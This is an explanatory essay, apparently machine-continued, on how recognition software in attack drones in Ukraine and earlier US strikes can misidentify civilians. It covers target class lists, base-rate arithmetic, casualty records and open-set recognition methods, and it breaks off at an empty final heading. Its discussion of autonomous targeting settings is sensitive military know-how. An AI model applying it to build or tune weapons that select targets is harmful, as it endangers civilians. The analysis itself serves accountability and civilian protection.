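Soldiers on both sides of the war in Ukraine often travel to and from the front in civilian vehicles. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, published in June 2025, explains that target-recognition software can pick out tanks and howitzers fairly easily because they look so unlike anything else a drone is likely to film, but these now mostly stay away from the front line. A car full of soldiers looks like any other car, and the article suggests that a drone would struggle to tell the two apart without seeing people in uniform get in.

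A developer who leaves cars off the class list will miss much of the enemy's traffic, but adding them makes the software report civilian cars too. The label "car" is also much weaker evidence that a vehicle is military than the label "tank", because many civilians drive cars and very few drive tanks. Suppose that 60% of the military vehicles on a road are ordinary cars and vans, and so are 95% of the civilian ones. Even a correct label of "car or van" then multiplies the odds that a vehicle is military by 60/95, or about 0.6, which makes it slight evidence that the vehicle is civilian.

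An attacker therefore has to judge a car by where it is, when it travels and how it moves, the kinds of clues that American analysts misread in Kabul and West Mosul. A car carrying troops can be a lawful target, but the presumption of civilian use applies in cases of doubt, and a picture of a car on a road usually leaves considerable doubt about its use.

### What ZIR's software can report

ZIR System, the Ukrainian company that developed the ZIR module, presented its software in November 2024, according to Diakonov (2024) in *Ukrainian company develops AI for UAVs that automatically detects and strikes targets*. The developer had given an interview to the military news site Militarnyi, whose article *Ukrainian Developers Develop AI-Driven Automatic Guidance System for Kamikaze Drones* says that the software recognises seven types of target but lists eight: infantry, cars, minivans, trucks,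 air defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks.

Militarnyi presents everything on the list as a type of target, which suggests that cars are included as possible targets and not only to help the software tell them from armoured vehicles. For now, a box around a car does not necessarily lead to an attack, because the software can track several objects at once and someone can select which of them to hit.

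That safeguard may not last, since the company wants the module to fly, find targets and attack them on its own. CSIS describes how this could work without a radio link, with the user uploading a mission to find and destroy targets within a set zone. An operator would no longer choose between boxes on a screen, so whether a car counts as a target would have to be decided before launch. Counting cars as targets might be defensible in a strip beside the trenches that every civilian has left, but in a village 20 kilometres further back the same setting would put every driver at risk, even though the software would be working the same way.

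The list's only class for people is "infantry", so a system using it must either report a farmer walking along a road as infantry or not report the farmer at all. The list also has no class for motorcycles, so a civilian riding one might well be reported as infantry too. A label such as "person" would not imply that someone is a soldier. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian DevDroid Deploys AI-Driven Target Detection for UGV Platforms* describes software for armed ground robots that has one mode for alerting the operator to anything that moves and another for detecting people. An operator who is told "infantry" rather than "person" may think they no longer need to work out who it is.

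Distance makes it harder for a pilot to correct the label. Militarnyi gives a range of 150 to 800 metres for automatic recognition, depending on the type of target. Suppose the drone's camera has a 90-degree lens and records an image 1,920 pixels wide. At 800 metres each pixel covers about 83 centimetres, so a car 4.5 metres long spans five pixels and a person's shoulders span less than one. At 150 metres the car spans about 29 pixels and the shoulders three. The pilot might see a child in the back seat only in the last moments of the flight, when jamming may already have cut the video.

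CSIS says the company trained its software on open-source data, while Militarnyi mentions a specially created database. Both may be true if the company built its database from public images. More pictures of cars would not help the software distinguish cars carrying soldiers from other cars, unless they look different from the air.

### The Ukrainian dataset

Ukrainian forces use more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets, and more than 200 companies produce drones with AI, according to *Smart weapons*, which Ukraine's Ministry of Defence published in September 2026. The ministry wants every drone at the front to have such technology. Many of these products do not choose targets. The 46 AI products on the government's defence marketplace include image stabilisers and guidance modules as well as target recognition.

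The ministry also lets Ukrainian companies train their models on 5 million labelled battlefield frames through a platform called Avengers Labs. The range of what the set includes depends more on the number of separate scenes than on the number of frames, and the ministry doesn't say how many scenes there are. Video commonly runs at 30 frames a second, so if the labellers had marked every frame, the set would cover only 46 hours of footage. They probably took the frames from far more video than that.

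The ministry's target list covers tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets such as drones, but no civilian class. The Avengers team checks finished models on a separate set of images, and the public description of that set doesn't mention a civilian class either. CSIS gives the example of a Russian tank in different colours, under camouflage, hidden in a bush or behind an anti-drone net. Such images are a good test of whether software can find a hidden tank. CSIS says that the set also allows an accurate assessment of false alarms, but does not say whether it includes farm tractors, family cars or people at a bus stop. Neither the ministry nor CSIS reports results from tests on civilian scenes, though Ukraine may run such tests and keep them secret.

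The ministry's main performance figure is that the software detects 70% of the enemy equipment shown in drone video, taking 2.2 seconds for each item. This figure accounts for missed equipment but not false alarms. If the video shows 100 Russian vehicles and the software finds 70, the figure is 70% whether the software also flags five civilian trucks or 500. A developer could raise the figure by lowering the confidence threshold, which would normally also produce more false alarms.

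According to the ministry, a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and attacking a target. This protects civilians if the operator has a clear picture and some time, but an operator looking at five pixels labelled "car" has little more information than the software. There are also exceptions. Ukraine's armed forces are testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told The New York Times (summarised in Meduza's *NYT*, 2026). Nobody has reported deaths from those attacks.

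### A market in Velykyi Burluk

Russia has probably gone further with the V2U, an attack drone with a 3-kilogram warhead and a range of 80 to 100 kilometres. Ukrainian military intelligence says the drone can use AI to search for and select targets. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes that it is likely fully autonomous, because the drones Ukraine examined had computers able to run recognition software but lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. Bondar adds that Russia has kept using the drone "despite resulting civilian casualties".

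The most detailed public case comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian military radio specialist. In May 2025 he reported that seven V2U drones had attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk in the Kharkiv region. They circled above it, apparently recognising one another by coloured wing markings, and then dived. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) says they targeted a cluster of vehicles near a parcel office and people at a nearby market. Calibre Defence calls the attack an attempted strike. According to Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*, Beskrestnov later said a drone had attacked a market crowd.

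It is tempting to treat this as software mistaking shoppers for soldiers. It may have been, but at least three explanations fit.

- The software had classes for vehicles and people and found both. It then made no recognition error, and the fault lay with whoever put those classes on the list and sent the drones to a village.
- The software had only military classes, and the cars were false alarms. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* says that the V2U looks for matches with stored images of tanks, rocket launchers, artillery and air defences.
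- A person chose the target. Ukrainian intelligence said in June 2025 that an operator could fly the V2U over a mobile phone network, and the drones over the village may have carried the necessary modem. Beskrestnov reported finding versions without one, but that was a later discovery.

Calibre Defence says it is unclear what the drones had been trained to attack, so there is no good way to choose between the first two explanations. The number of drones doesn't help much, because seven copies of the same program, given similar views of the same car, are more likely to share a mistake than seven people judging independently.

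The third explanation is plausible because Russian drone pilots have often attacked civilians they could see clearly. The Institute for the Study of War notes that people call the practice a "human safari" and that a United Nations inquiry found it amounted to war crimes and crimes against humanity. A drone strike on a market is therefore weak evidence of machine error. The people and cars may also have had some military connection, since soldiers shop at markets and collect parcels, and Long War Journal's discussion of the case assumes that the targets were civilian.

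The risk to civilians depends more on the drone's range than on the quality of its software. A system limited to a few kilometres will mostly encounter vehicles close to the fighting. Euromaidan Press reports V2Us flying as far as 60 kilometres behind the front, where people still go to market, so including cars as a target class would endanger far more civilians.

### Propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia

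On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia as people ran for shelter. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap design. According to Bondar, it started with civilian engineers and volunteers working at "garage" level, and the Russian state later began to mass-produce it.

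Much more is known about this drone's software than about the V2U's. Ukrainian experts found that the computer module was not encrypted. The module held terrain images, which could keep the drone on course, and code showing which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. According to The Insider, which also summarises the New York Times investigation, these included propane tanks. An operator had directed the drone to a particular petrol station, where the software was supposed to find the final target.

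The drone failed to get round a building and exploded before reaching the tanks, scattering shrapnel; CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) says it hit a wall. Nothing suggests that the software mistook a person for a propane tank, or a propane tank for a weapon. The error was in the drone's flying and came after the decision to attack a petrol station.

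Better recognition would not have made the plan safer, because if the drone had flown perfectly and found the propane, the explosion might have killed more people. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, accepts that the three people were not the target, but argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime. Fuel can be a military objective if an army is using it, but detecting a propane tank doesn't show this, because homes, cafés and farms keep propane too. When cars are on the class list, the attacker can at least say that some of them carry soldiers. It is harder to see what military use a propane tank at a city petrol station has.

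The evidence that the drone was autonomous is fairly strong, but nearly all of it comes from the Ukrainian side. Meduza reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator's signal, and that this one flew in a group of about six that sent out no radio signals. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the small Nvidia computer in each. Nvidia confirmed the computers' identity from the photographs. The newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

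Bondar called the Zaporizhzhia attack the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. Three months before the attack, however, Bondar had said that the V2U had caused civilian casualties. Both statements can be true if the earlier victims were injured rather than killed, or if nobody could document how the drones had chosen them. The evidence in the V2U case is largely what an observer saw or heard about, while investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the code.

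### A van at Barisha

A human decision before each attack might have prevented some of these deaths, if the person deciding wanted to spare civilians. But such a decision may involve little scrutiny. At Barisha in 2019, a commander called in a strike on Barakat and two other farm workers after Maven detected their van.

Maven's part in this became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Shabibi relies on. NPR's earlier report, *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023), focuses on people and does not mention AI. It describes a partly censored military report that NPR sued to obtain. Together, the two accounts let readers separate what the software detected from what people concluded.

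| Claim | Source of the claim | What is known now |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle is on the road | Maven | Correct |
| The van is hostile | US troops and commanders | They relied mainly on its failure to stop after warning shots |
| The van carries weapons or explosives | A US pilot, after seeing apparent secondary explosions | The military's report could not establish what exploded |
| Someone in the van fired at helicopters | "Initial reports", according to a US defence official | Another official wrote in 2020 that there was no shooting from the van |
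| The men were enemy fighters | The military's review | Central Command found no record of the intelligence file that an analyst had recommended |

Only the first row is about recognition, and Maven identified the vehicle correctly. Shabibi's retelling of Manson's account does not include the wording of the alert or any confidence score, so Maven may have reported more than a vehicle. Neither account suggests that it labelled the men as fighters.

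American forces took about a minute to judge the van hostile. At 11:26 p.m. it approached a junction where they had just been fighting, then turned onto the road towards Baghdadi's compound. Troops were about 344 metres ahead. They watched the van drive 165 metres, which would have taken about 25 seconds at 15 miles an hour, without trying to warn it off. An aircraft then fired across the road, 15 to 20 metres in front of the van. NPR calculated that at the same speed the driver would have had two or three seconds to react, at night on an unlit road. The van kept going, and the aircraft hit it.

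General Kenneth McKenzie, who later defended the Kabul strike, said a few days after the raid that the van "displayed hostile intent". The troops had reason to be afraid. The van was by then about 180 metres away, and a car bomb travelling at 30 miles an hour would have reached them in 13 seconds. But a driver who had not understood the warning, or had not had time to brake, would have done the same thing. According to the military's report, troops had also fired earlier near the village to keep civilians indoors. Barakat told NPR that he and his friends had seen no such warning.

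The alert was accurate, but it may still have mattered, because without it the troops might have noticed the van later or not at all. Lawfare, also drawing on Manson's book, describes one of Maven's earlier successes, a raid in which an algorithm noticed someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. But more than half of Maven's detections in that early period were wrong, so a commander with that history in mind might reasonably worry about whether an alert was real. At Barisha there really was a vehicle on the road, and confirming that could easily have felt like confirming a threat.

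The US military rejected Barakat's claim. Its review concluded that the men had shown hostile intent by ignoring the warning shots, and Central Command told NPR that the allegations of civilian casualties were "not credible". Reviewers questioned Barakat's account but apparently never contacted him. An aid group had receipts showing that he had been taking olives to a press in the days before the attack, which supports his account of his work, though not of that drive.

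The reviewers also objected that photographs of the burnt van had no metadata, the record of time and place that a camera stores with an image. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* points out that most social media companies remove it automatically. The monitoring group Airwars found no mention of metadata in 93 earlier requests for information from military reviewers, and apparently none in 1,300 of the military's own reviews. If the military always required metadata, few photographs from a war zone would count as evidence.

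The results of the second review have not been released, so the people in the van officially remain enemy fighters. Anyone who used the military's records to measure Maven's performance would therefore count Barisha as a success because the software found a hostile vehicle that people had missed.

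## How often such scenes occur and how often they are misread

Estimating how common these errors are requires three separate rates: how often a kind of scene occurs, how often people or software misread it, and how often a misreading leads to an attack. A list of cases like Kabul and Barisha doesn't provide these rates, however long it is. As an invented example, suppose an army's drones observe 10,000 vehicles a day, and one in 10,000 is a military vehicle that a farmer is towing. If software misreads half of these tows and one misreading in ten leads to an attack, the army will attack 1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 tows a day, or one every 20 days on average. Public records contain only partial data on the real rates.

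Deliberate attacks on civilians, such as the Russian drone attacks in the Kherson region that a United Nations inquiry condemned, don't belong in the error rate, because a pilot who knowingly chases a civilian has not misread the scene. Counting those deaths as errors would exaggerate how often recognition fails and suggest that better software could have prevented them.

### Counting towed tanks

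The Ukrainian farmers are famous, but there is little good evidence of how many vehicles they towed. The first video seems to have appeared online on 28 February 2022, four days after the invasion began. In mid-March Vice found about half a dozen clips circulating. Bellingcat, a group that investigates images from conflicts, told the magazine that it had not verified any of them or worked out where they were filmed.

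Fakes were soon circulating too. Reyes (2022), in *Facebook post uses edited images of Ukrainian farmers towing Russian weaponry*, checked a collage of five pictures. Someone had made three of them by adding tractors to old photographs of a Russian aircraft carrier, a submarine in France and a rocket in Kazakhstan. The fourth showed a tractor pulling a real fighter jet, but the jet was Croatian and was being taken to a display in Zagreb in 2011, according to Snopes' *Is This Tractor Towing a Russian Jet Captured in Ukraine?*. Reyes could not establish whether the fifth, which showed a tractor with a tank, was authentic.

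Many of the ordinary clips of tanks in fields are probably genuine, and a doctored picture of a warship is weak evidence against them. AFP's reporters met people at Mala Rogan and Slatyne who had taken vehicles. RFE/RL's *Ukrainian Tractors Versus Russian Armor* describes the towed vehicles as usually abandoned, broken down or out of fuel, which fits what those people said.

The number of clips is a poor guide to the number of tows, because several people may have filmed the same tow and many tows may have gone unfilmed. Farmers Weekly's *Praise for Ukrainian farmers capturing Russian military kit* called new videos "almost a daily spectacle" in late March, and 19FortyFive mentioned dozens of examples from the first three months. The Armourer's Bench's *Supercut* compiles clips of everything from trucks to T-80 tanks but gives no total. Some clips also show the army's work. In one that Farmers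 Weekly describes, a tractor took away an armoured carrier that Ukrainian Territorial Defence fighters had captured at Huliaipole.

Oryx (2022), a running list of equipment losses compiled from photographs and video, showed that Ukraine had captured almost 370 Russian armoured vehicles by 25 March 2022, including 122 tanks. That is about 12 a day, and someone had to drive or tow away any that were not left in place. A later version lists 23,703 Russian losses of all kinds, including 2,830 captured and 1,199 abandoned. None of these figures shows who moved a vehicle, and farmers may also have hauled away wrecks that the list counts as destroyed.

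Even on a generous guess, towing would have been very rare. If farmers towed 500 vehicles in the first 90 days and each journey took an hour, that would be 500 hours of towing over 2,160 hours, or an average of less than one tow in progress at any moment in the whole of Ukraine.

A drone crew, though, needs to know what share of the moving armoured vehicles in its own area are under tow. That share could be large in a district that Russian troops left the day before, and it changes with the fighting. 19FortyFive noted that the videos became less frequent as the war went on, then returned with Ukraine's counteroffensive.

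Civilians who carry guns or leave in army trucks are probably far more common than farmers who tow tanks. A complete census of gun owners would not show how many rifles a drone would see outdoors on a given day, because it would include rifles kept at home. Similarly, an evacuation total would not show how many people left in army trucks, because it would include those who left by train or in their own cars.

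### What the American casualty files count

A tow may be caught on video, but a misreading often goes unrecorded unless an outsider checks. In June 2023 Russia released a grainy gun-sight video to support its claim to have destroyed advanced Ukrainian tanks. The video showed the destruction of a tractor, according to an Associated Press analysis published in the Los Angeles Times, *Russia boasted of blowing up an advanced Ukrainian tank* (2023). Either the crew or whoever chose the video may have made the mistake.

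The best statistics come from the confidential US assessments that documented the strikes in Iraq and Syria described earlier. Khan and The New York Times obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 such assessments, for strikes between September 2014 and January 2018. The military classed 216 of the 1,311 reports, or about 16%, as credible, meaning it concluded that a strike had more likely than not caused civilian casualties.

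The newspaper also visited the sites of 60 credible incidents. At 35 of them, reporters found the exact point of impact and spoke to survivors and witnesses. Their findings differ sharply from the military's.

| Factor | Share of credible cases in the files | Share of incidents at visited sites | Share of deaths and injuries at visited sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | 4% | 17% | Nearly a third |
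| Failure to detect civilians | About a fifth | 37% | Nearly three-quarters |

The rows overlap because a crew can misjudge one person and overlook another. The figures from the visited sites also rest on few cases. The 17% represents about ten incidents if it refers to all 60 sites, or about six if it refers to only the 35. These sites were not a random sample, and even if they had been, six out of 35 would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 8% and 33%.

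A recogniser that reports a family car as a military vehicle raises a false alarm, and one that fails to detect a farmer produces a miss. If people's errors are any guide, misses may lead to more civilian deaths than false alarms.

A share of incidents can also differ greatly from a share of deaths, because a few strikes kill many people. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes an official US review of two attacks in Yemen in 2025. Those two attacks killed about a tenth as many civilians as the 1,417 the military had acknowledged killing by late 2021 in its whole air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria.

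### What the files leave out

The military probably undercounts misidentification more than other errors. In more than half of the credible cases, one or two civilians entered the target area after an aircraft had fired, which strike video can show clearly. When a crew mistakes a farmer for a fighter, the video seems to show a dead fighter. The military recognizes the mistake only if it believes someone who contradicts the crew, and Khan found that reviewers had interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases.

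Larry Lewis, the former government adviser who called the Kabul strike negligent, made a similar argument in a dissenting footnote to a 2018 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He and a colleague wrote that one should expect "systematic undercounting" of misidentifications with few American troops on the ground. The gap between 4% and 17% is what one would expect if they were right.

Some reports never reached the credible category because the military had too little video to judge them. Hathaway and Khan, in *“Mistakes” in War*, analyse the same files and describe a review of four targets that American forces struck in Tabqa, Syria, in March 2017. The reviewers accepted that ten civilians had died at two supposed headquarters. They rejected claims about a supposed police station and weapons factory, although detailed allegations with photographs and videos had appeared online. They had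 no video of the police station strike, and their two minutes of video from after the factory strike were partly obscured by heat and smoke. Error rates calculated from credible cases alone leave out both strikes.

Even the records of accepted cases can be incomplete. Hathaway and Khan report that the military acknowledged killing or injuring children in 27% of credible incidents, compared with 62% in the newspaper's sample of visited sites. Before a 2015 strike on two homes in Mosul, the military took men opening and closing a gate as a sign of controlled access to an Islamic State building. Reviewers had no recording to check because of an equipment error.

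People made nearly all the errors in these files. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven reached Iraq and Syria in December 2017. The files end the following month, so they show how often trained people misread civilians in a well-resourced campaign, but not how often software does.

### Why Afghanistan looks so different

In Afghanistan, misidentification caused a far larger share of incidents. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on research by CNA, an American military research organisation, into about 2,000 incidents in several wars. About half the time, troops in Afghanistan had attacked civilians because they mistook them for the enemy. US commanders had assumed that civilians died because they were close to a real target.

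*Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), an earlier paper by Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis at the US Joint Staff, calls misidentification the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. Lewis also wrote this paper, so it does little to confirm the later estimate independently.

Part of the contrast with Iraq and Syria is probably real. The files Khan obtained cover airstrikes, while the Afghan research also covers soldiers at checkpoints, who might have only seconds to decide whether an approaching driver was a threat. Many misidentifications in Afghanistan began with troops who thought they were defending themselves. The rest may come from better investigation in Afghanistan. Reliable counts there began only in 2009, the war's eighth year, but from then on analysts compared military records with outside information.

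The 4% and "about half" figures are shares of harmful incidents, not error rates. If misidentification causes half of 100 incidents in one war and a tenth of 2,000 in another, the second war has the smaller share but four times as many misidentifications.

Error rates can also change quickly when procedures change. American forces in Iraq caused more than 500 civilian casualties at checkpoints and around convoys in the first half of 2005, mostly by firing at people who seemed threatening. They changed their tactics in the middle of that year and casualties fell significantly, according to Lewis and Ilachinski. In Afghanistan, a ban on warning shots increased harm overall. Commanders introduced it because a few such shots had harmed civilians, but it took away one of soldiers' only ways to warn drivers, and soldiers could mistake a driver who had not been warned for one who was ignoring a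 warning.

### Misreadings that people catch

Every credible case in the files ended in an attack, so they cannot show how many misreadings people caught in time. Lewis and Ilachinski describe two that were caught. The crew of an attack helicopter saw two figures digging in a road that military forces often used and thought they might be laying a bomb. The crew did not need to attack immediately, so they moved to another position, where they could clearly see that the figures were children. In the other case, a car kept approaching a checkpoint after a soldier had fired a warning flare. The soldier noticed that the air was hazy and fired a second flare, and the driver stopped.

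If crews correct nine misreadings for every one they act on, a casualty file contains a tenth of all misreadings, and if they correct only one, it contains half. The same number of deaths could therefore result from poor recognition with careful checking or from good recognition with little checking.

CNA's main measure is the share of strikes that harm civilians, which is useful for tracking a campaign from month to month. In January 2011 analysts saw this share rising for several types of operation in Afghanistan and alerted the international force's headquarters. The headquarters changed its procedures, and the share went back down. But the measure counts only strikes, so it leaves out everyone whom a crew watched, suspected and then let go. An army using recognition software could fill this gap by recording every alert, including those a reviewer dismissed.

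### Somalia after Maven arrived

Airwars has made the best-known attempt to link civilian deaths to recognition software. It compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
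|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

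The rise in the proportion of harmful strikes, from roughly nine of 64 before to 31 of 153 after, is weaker evidence than it seems. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

Washington had also loosened its rules for strikes. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, the retired general who led American special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, the military could now attack anyone it considered a member of al-Shabaab, the main insurgent group, whereas previously the person also had to pose a threat to the United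 States. Officers further down the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

These changes could explain the whole increase even if software contributed nothing. The causes are even harder to separate because the new rules applied for about nine of the 24 months before Maven arrived. A better test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed and that AI's role is almost impossible to establish from so few known cases.

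Software may still have played a part. Maven was meant to find more targets faster, so one would expect strikes to rise if it worked. Its first models correctly detected less than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%, according to Katrina Manson's book, as cited by Bot Mutiny. Those figures aren't specific to Somalia, and Maven may have done better there because its developers had first trained it on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage.

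Shabibi concludes more narrowly that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support this conclusion, but they also do not support the claim that Maven made individual strikes more dangerous.

Repeating the comparison for current software would be harder. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* that the United States had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by early December, but that its Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

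### Why most alerts can be false

Even without good field data, the effect of a given error rate can be calculated. Suppose a drone observes 10,000 vehicles, of which 1% are military. Its software detects 95% of the military vehicles and mistakes 2% of the civilian ones for military. It will identify 293 vehicles as military, of which 95 are military and 198 are civilian. Only about 32% of its identifications are correct, even though both error rates sound low.

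The result depends heavily on the base rate, here the share of observed vehicles that are military. The table uses the same software and the same 10,000 vehicles throughout.

| Military share of vehicles | Correct reports | False alarms | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |
| 10% | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 0.1% | About 10 | About 200 | 5% |

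A developer who tests on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles will see the result in the top row. The software may perform almost as well beside the trenches, where hardly any civilians drive. If the same drone flies 60 kilometres behind the front with the same software, most of its reports may be wrong. Where only 1% of vehicles are military, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2% to about 0.05% for 95% of the reports to be correct.

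An average false alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate for unusual vehicles. If excavators and other odd-looking machines make up 1% of civilian vehicles, and the software mistakes half of them for military vehicles, they will cause about 50 false alarms for every 10,000 civilian vehicles. The average will still be 2% if the rate for all other civilian vehicles is about 1.5%. A test report that gives only the average would not show the higher rate for unusual vehicles.

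### How many tests a rare scene needs

A scene that makes up only one observation in 10,000 can still occur often enough to plan for. If an army has 100 drones and each one sees 100 vehicles a day, it makes 10,000 observations daily, so the scene will turn up once a day on average. It will not appear on about 37% of days, and on some days it will appear more than once.

Testers need far more than 10,000 trials to show that an error is this rare. If the software fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, testers need enough error-free trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

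n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For p = 1/10,000, this gives about 30,000 trials without a single error. If one error occurs, the number needed rises to about 47,000.

If tows made up one observation in 10,000, a recogniser that misread every towed tank but nothing else would have an error rate of 0.01%. Testers who checked 10,000 random observations would have a 37% chance of seeing no tows, and might approve software that always gets them wrong. With 30,000 observations, the chance of seeing none falls to 5%.

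The trials must also be independent, which video frames are not. At 30 frames a second, 30,000 frames is less than 17 minutes of video and might show only one tractor on one road. An update that changes the network restarts the count, because the earlier trials tested a different program.

Testing on tows alone is much more efficient. If the software read about 300 different tows without an error, testers could say with 95% confidence that it misreads fewer than 1% of them. At one tow a day, collecting 300 would take most of a year. If testers instead used public clips and managed to verify 50 separate ones, a perfect score would show only that the software misreads fewer than about 6% of tows. That estimate also assumes that the clips resemble what a drone sees, but people filmed many of them from the roadside.

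## Teaching a recogniser to reject what it does not know

Testing a recogniser on tows can reveal that it misreads them, but the recogniser still has the same fixed list of answers. Researchers have developed several ways to add "unknown" to that list.

Open-set recognition assigns objects to the listed classes and rejects everything else as unknown. Out-of-distribution detection flags any input unlike the training data, whatever its class. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a change in how a known class looks from the appearance of a new class. The software should still label a snow-covered tank as a tank, but it should reject a tractor as unknown if it belongs to no listed class. A method that looks only for unusual images may flag both.

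### What the main methods compute

The simplest method rejects any object whose top softmax share falls below a threshold. It would not have rejected the tractor in the earlier example, which got an 84% share for "tank" on very weak evidence.

An energy score keeps the information that softmax throws away. It is the logarithm of the total by which softmax divides:

S = ln[exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

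Researchers usually put a minus sign in front of S, so that low energy means familiar. The clear picture of a tank, with raw scores of 6, 3 and 1, had a total of 426, which gives an S of about 6.1. The tractor's scores of 1, -1 and -2 had a total of 3.22, which gives an S of about 1.2. A threshold of 4 separates them easily. Subtracting 5 from every raw score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers S by exactly 5.

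The same threshold would reject some real tanks. A tank in haze might produce raw scores of 3, 0 and -2, which give "tank" a 95% share but an S of only 3.1. An excavator that looks enough like a tank to score 6, 2 and 0 would pass with an S of 6.0.

Distance methods use the features that the network measures before it computes raw scores. The software stores the average features of each class and rejects an object that is far from all of these averages. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (Lee and Kim, 2024) describes a common version, the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each class normally varies. Suppose tanks typically vary by 2 units in one feature and by 0.5 in another, and the two vary independently. An object that is 2 units from the tank average in both features has a distance of √((2/2)² + (2/0.5)²), or about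 4.1, almost all of it from the second feature.

OpenMax uses distance to estimate the probability that an object is unknown. It measures how far the training images of each class lie from the class average, then fits a Weibull distribution, a curve often used for extreme values, to those distances. The curve gives the chance that a new object lies too far away to belong to the class. OpenMax moves that fraction of the class's raw score to "unknown" before applying softmax. Suppose an excavator gets the same scores as the clear tank, 6, 3 and 1, but the curve gives an 80% chance that its features are too far from the tank average. In a simplified version that adjusts only the top class, "tank" falls to 1.2 and "unknown" gets 4.8. Softmax then gives "unknown" 82%.

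OpenMax can reject an excavator that the energy score would accept, if the network's features distinguish it from a tank. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Known Meets Unknown* that distance methods struggle when the features of unlisted objects fall among those of listed ones.

Developers can also train the network on examples that belong to none of its classes. *Towards In-distribution Compatibility in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) describes the usual technique, outlier exposure, which penalises the network for favouring any class on such an image. If the network has three classes and a tractor fits none of them, the ideal output would be a probability of one third for each. The paper also argues that this training can conflict with classifying objects that do belong to its classes.

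All these methods score objects that a detector has already found, so they do nothing for a tractor that the detector treats as background. Open-set object detection tries to pick unlisted objects out of the background and mark them as unknown. Testing it is laborious because someone must label the unlisted objects too. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026), a study aimed at road traffic, added more than four times as many unknown-object labels as the original dataset had.

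### Fewer false acceptances, more false rejections

The false acceptance rate is the share of unlisted objects that the software gives a listed label. The false rejection rate is the share of listed objects that it calls unknown. A stricter threshold lowers false acceptance and raises false rejection, so neither figure means much without the other.

Many studies instead report a single number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) describes it as the chance that a random listed object scores higher than a random unlisted one. Random guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

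A recogniser with a high AUROC can still make many errors. *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026) tested software that identifies near-identical dwarf statues from photographs. The best of three image encoders had an AUROC of 0.93, but when the researchers set the threshold to accept 90% of listed statues, it also accepted 22% of unlisted ones. The other two accepted 38% and 67%. Using the gap between the two strongest matches, instead of the strength of the top match, reduced the best encoder's rate from 22% to about 8%.

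In a district with 100 tanks and 1,000 unlisted farm and building machines, a recogniser with the 22% rate would accept 90 tanks and about 220 machines, so fewer than a third of the objects it accepted would be tanks. At a rate of one in 13, it would accept about 77 machines, and slightly more than half of the accepted objects would be tanks. In both cases, someone would also have to check hundreds of "unknown" reports.

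### Results on radar and thermal images

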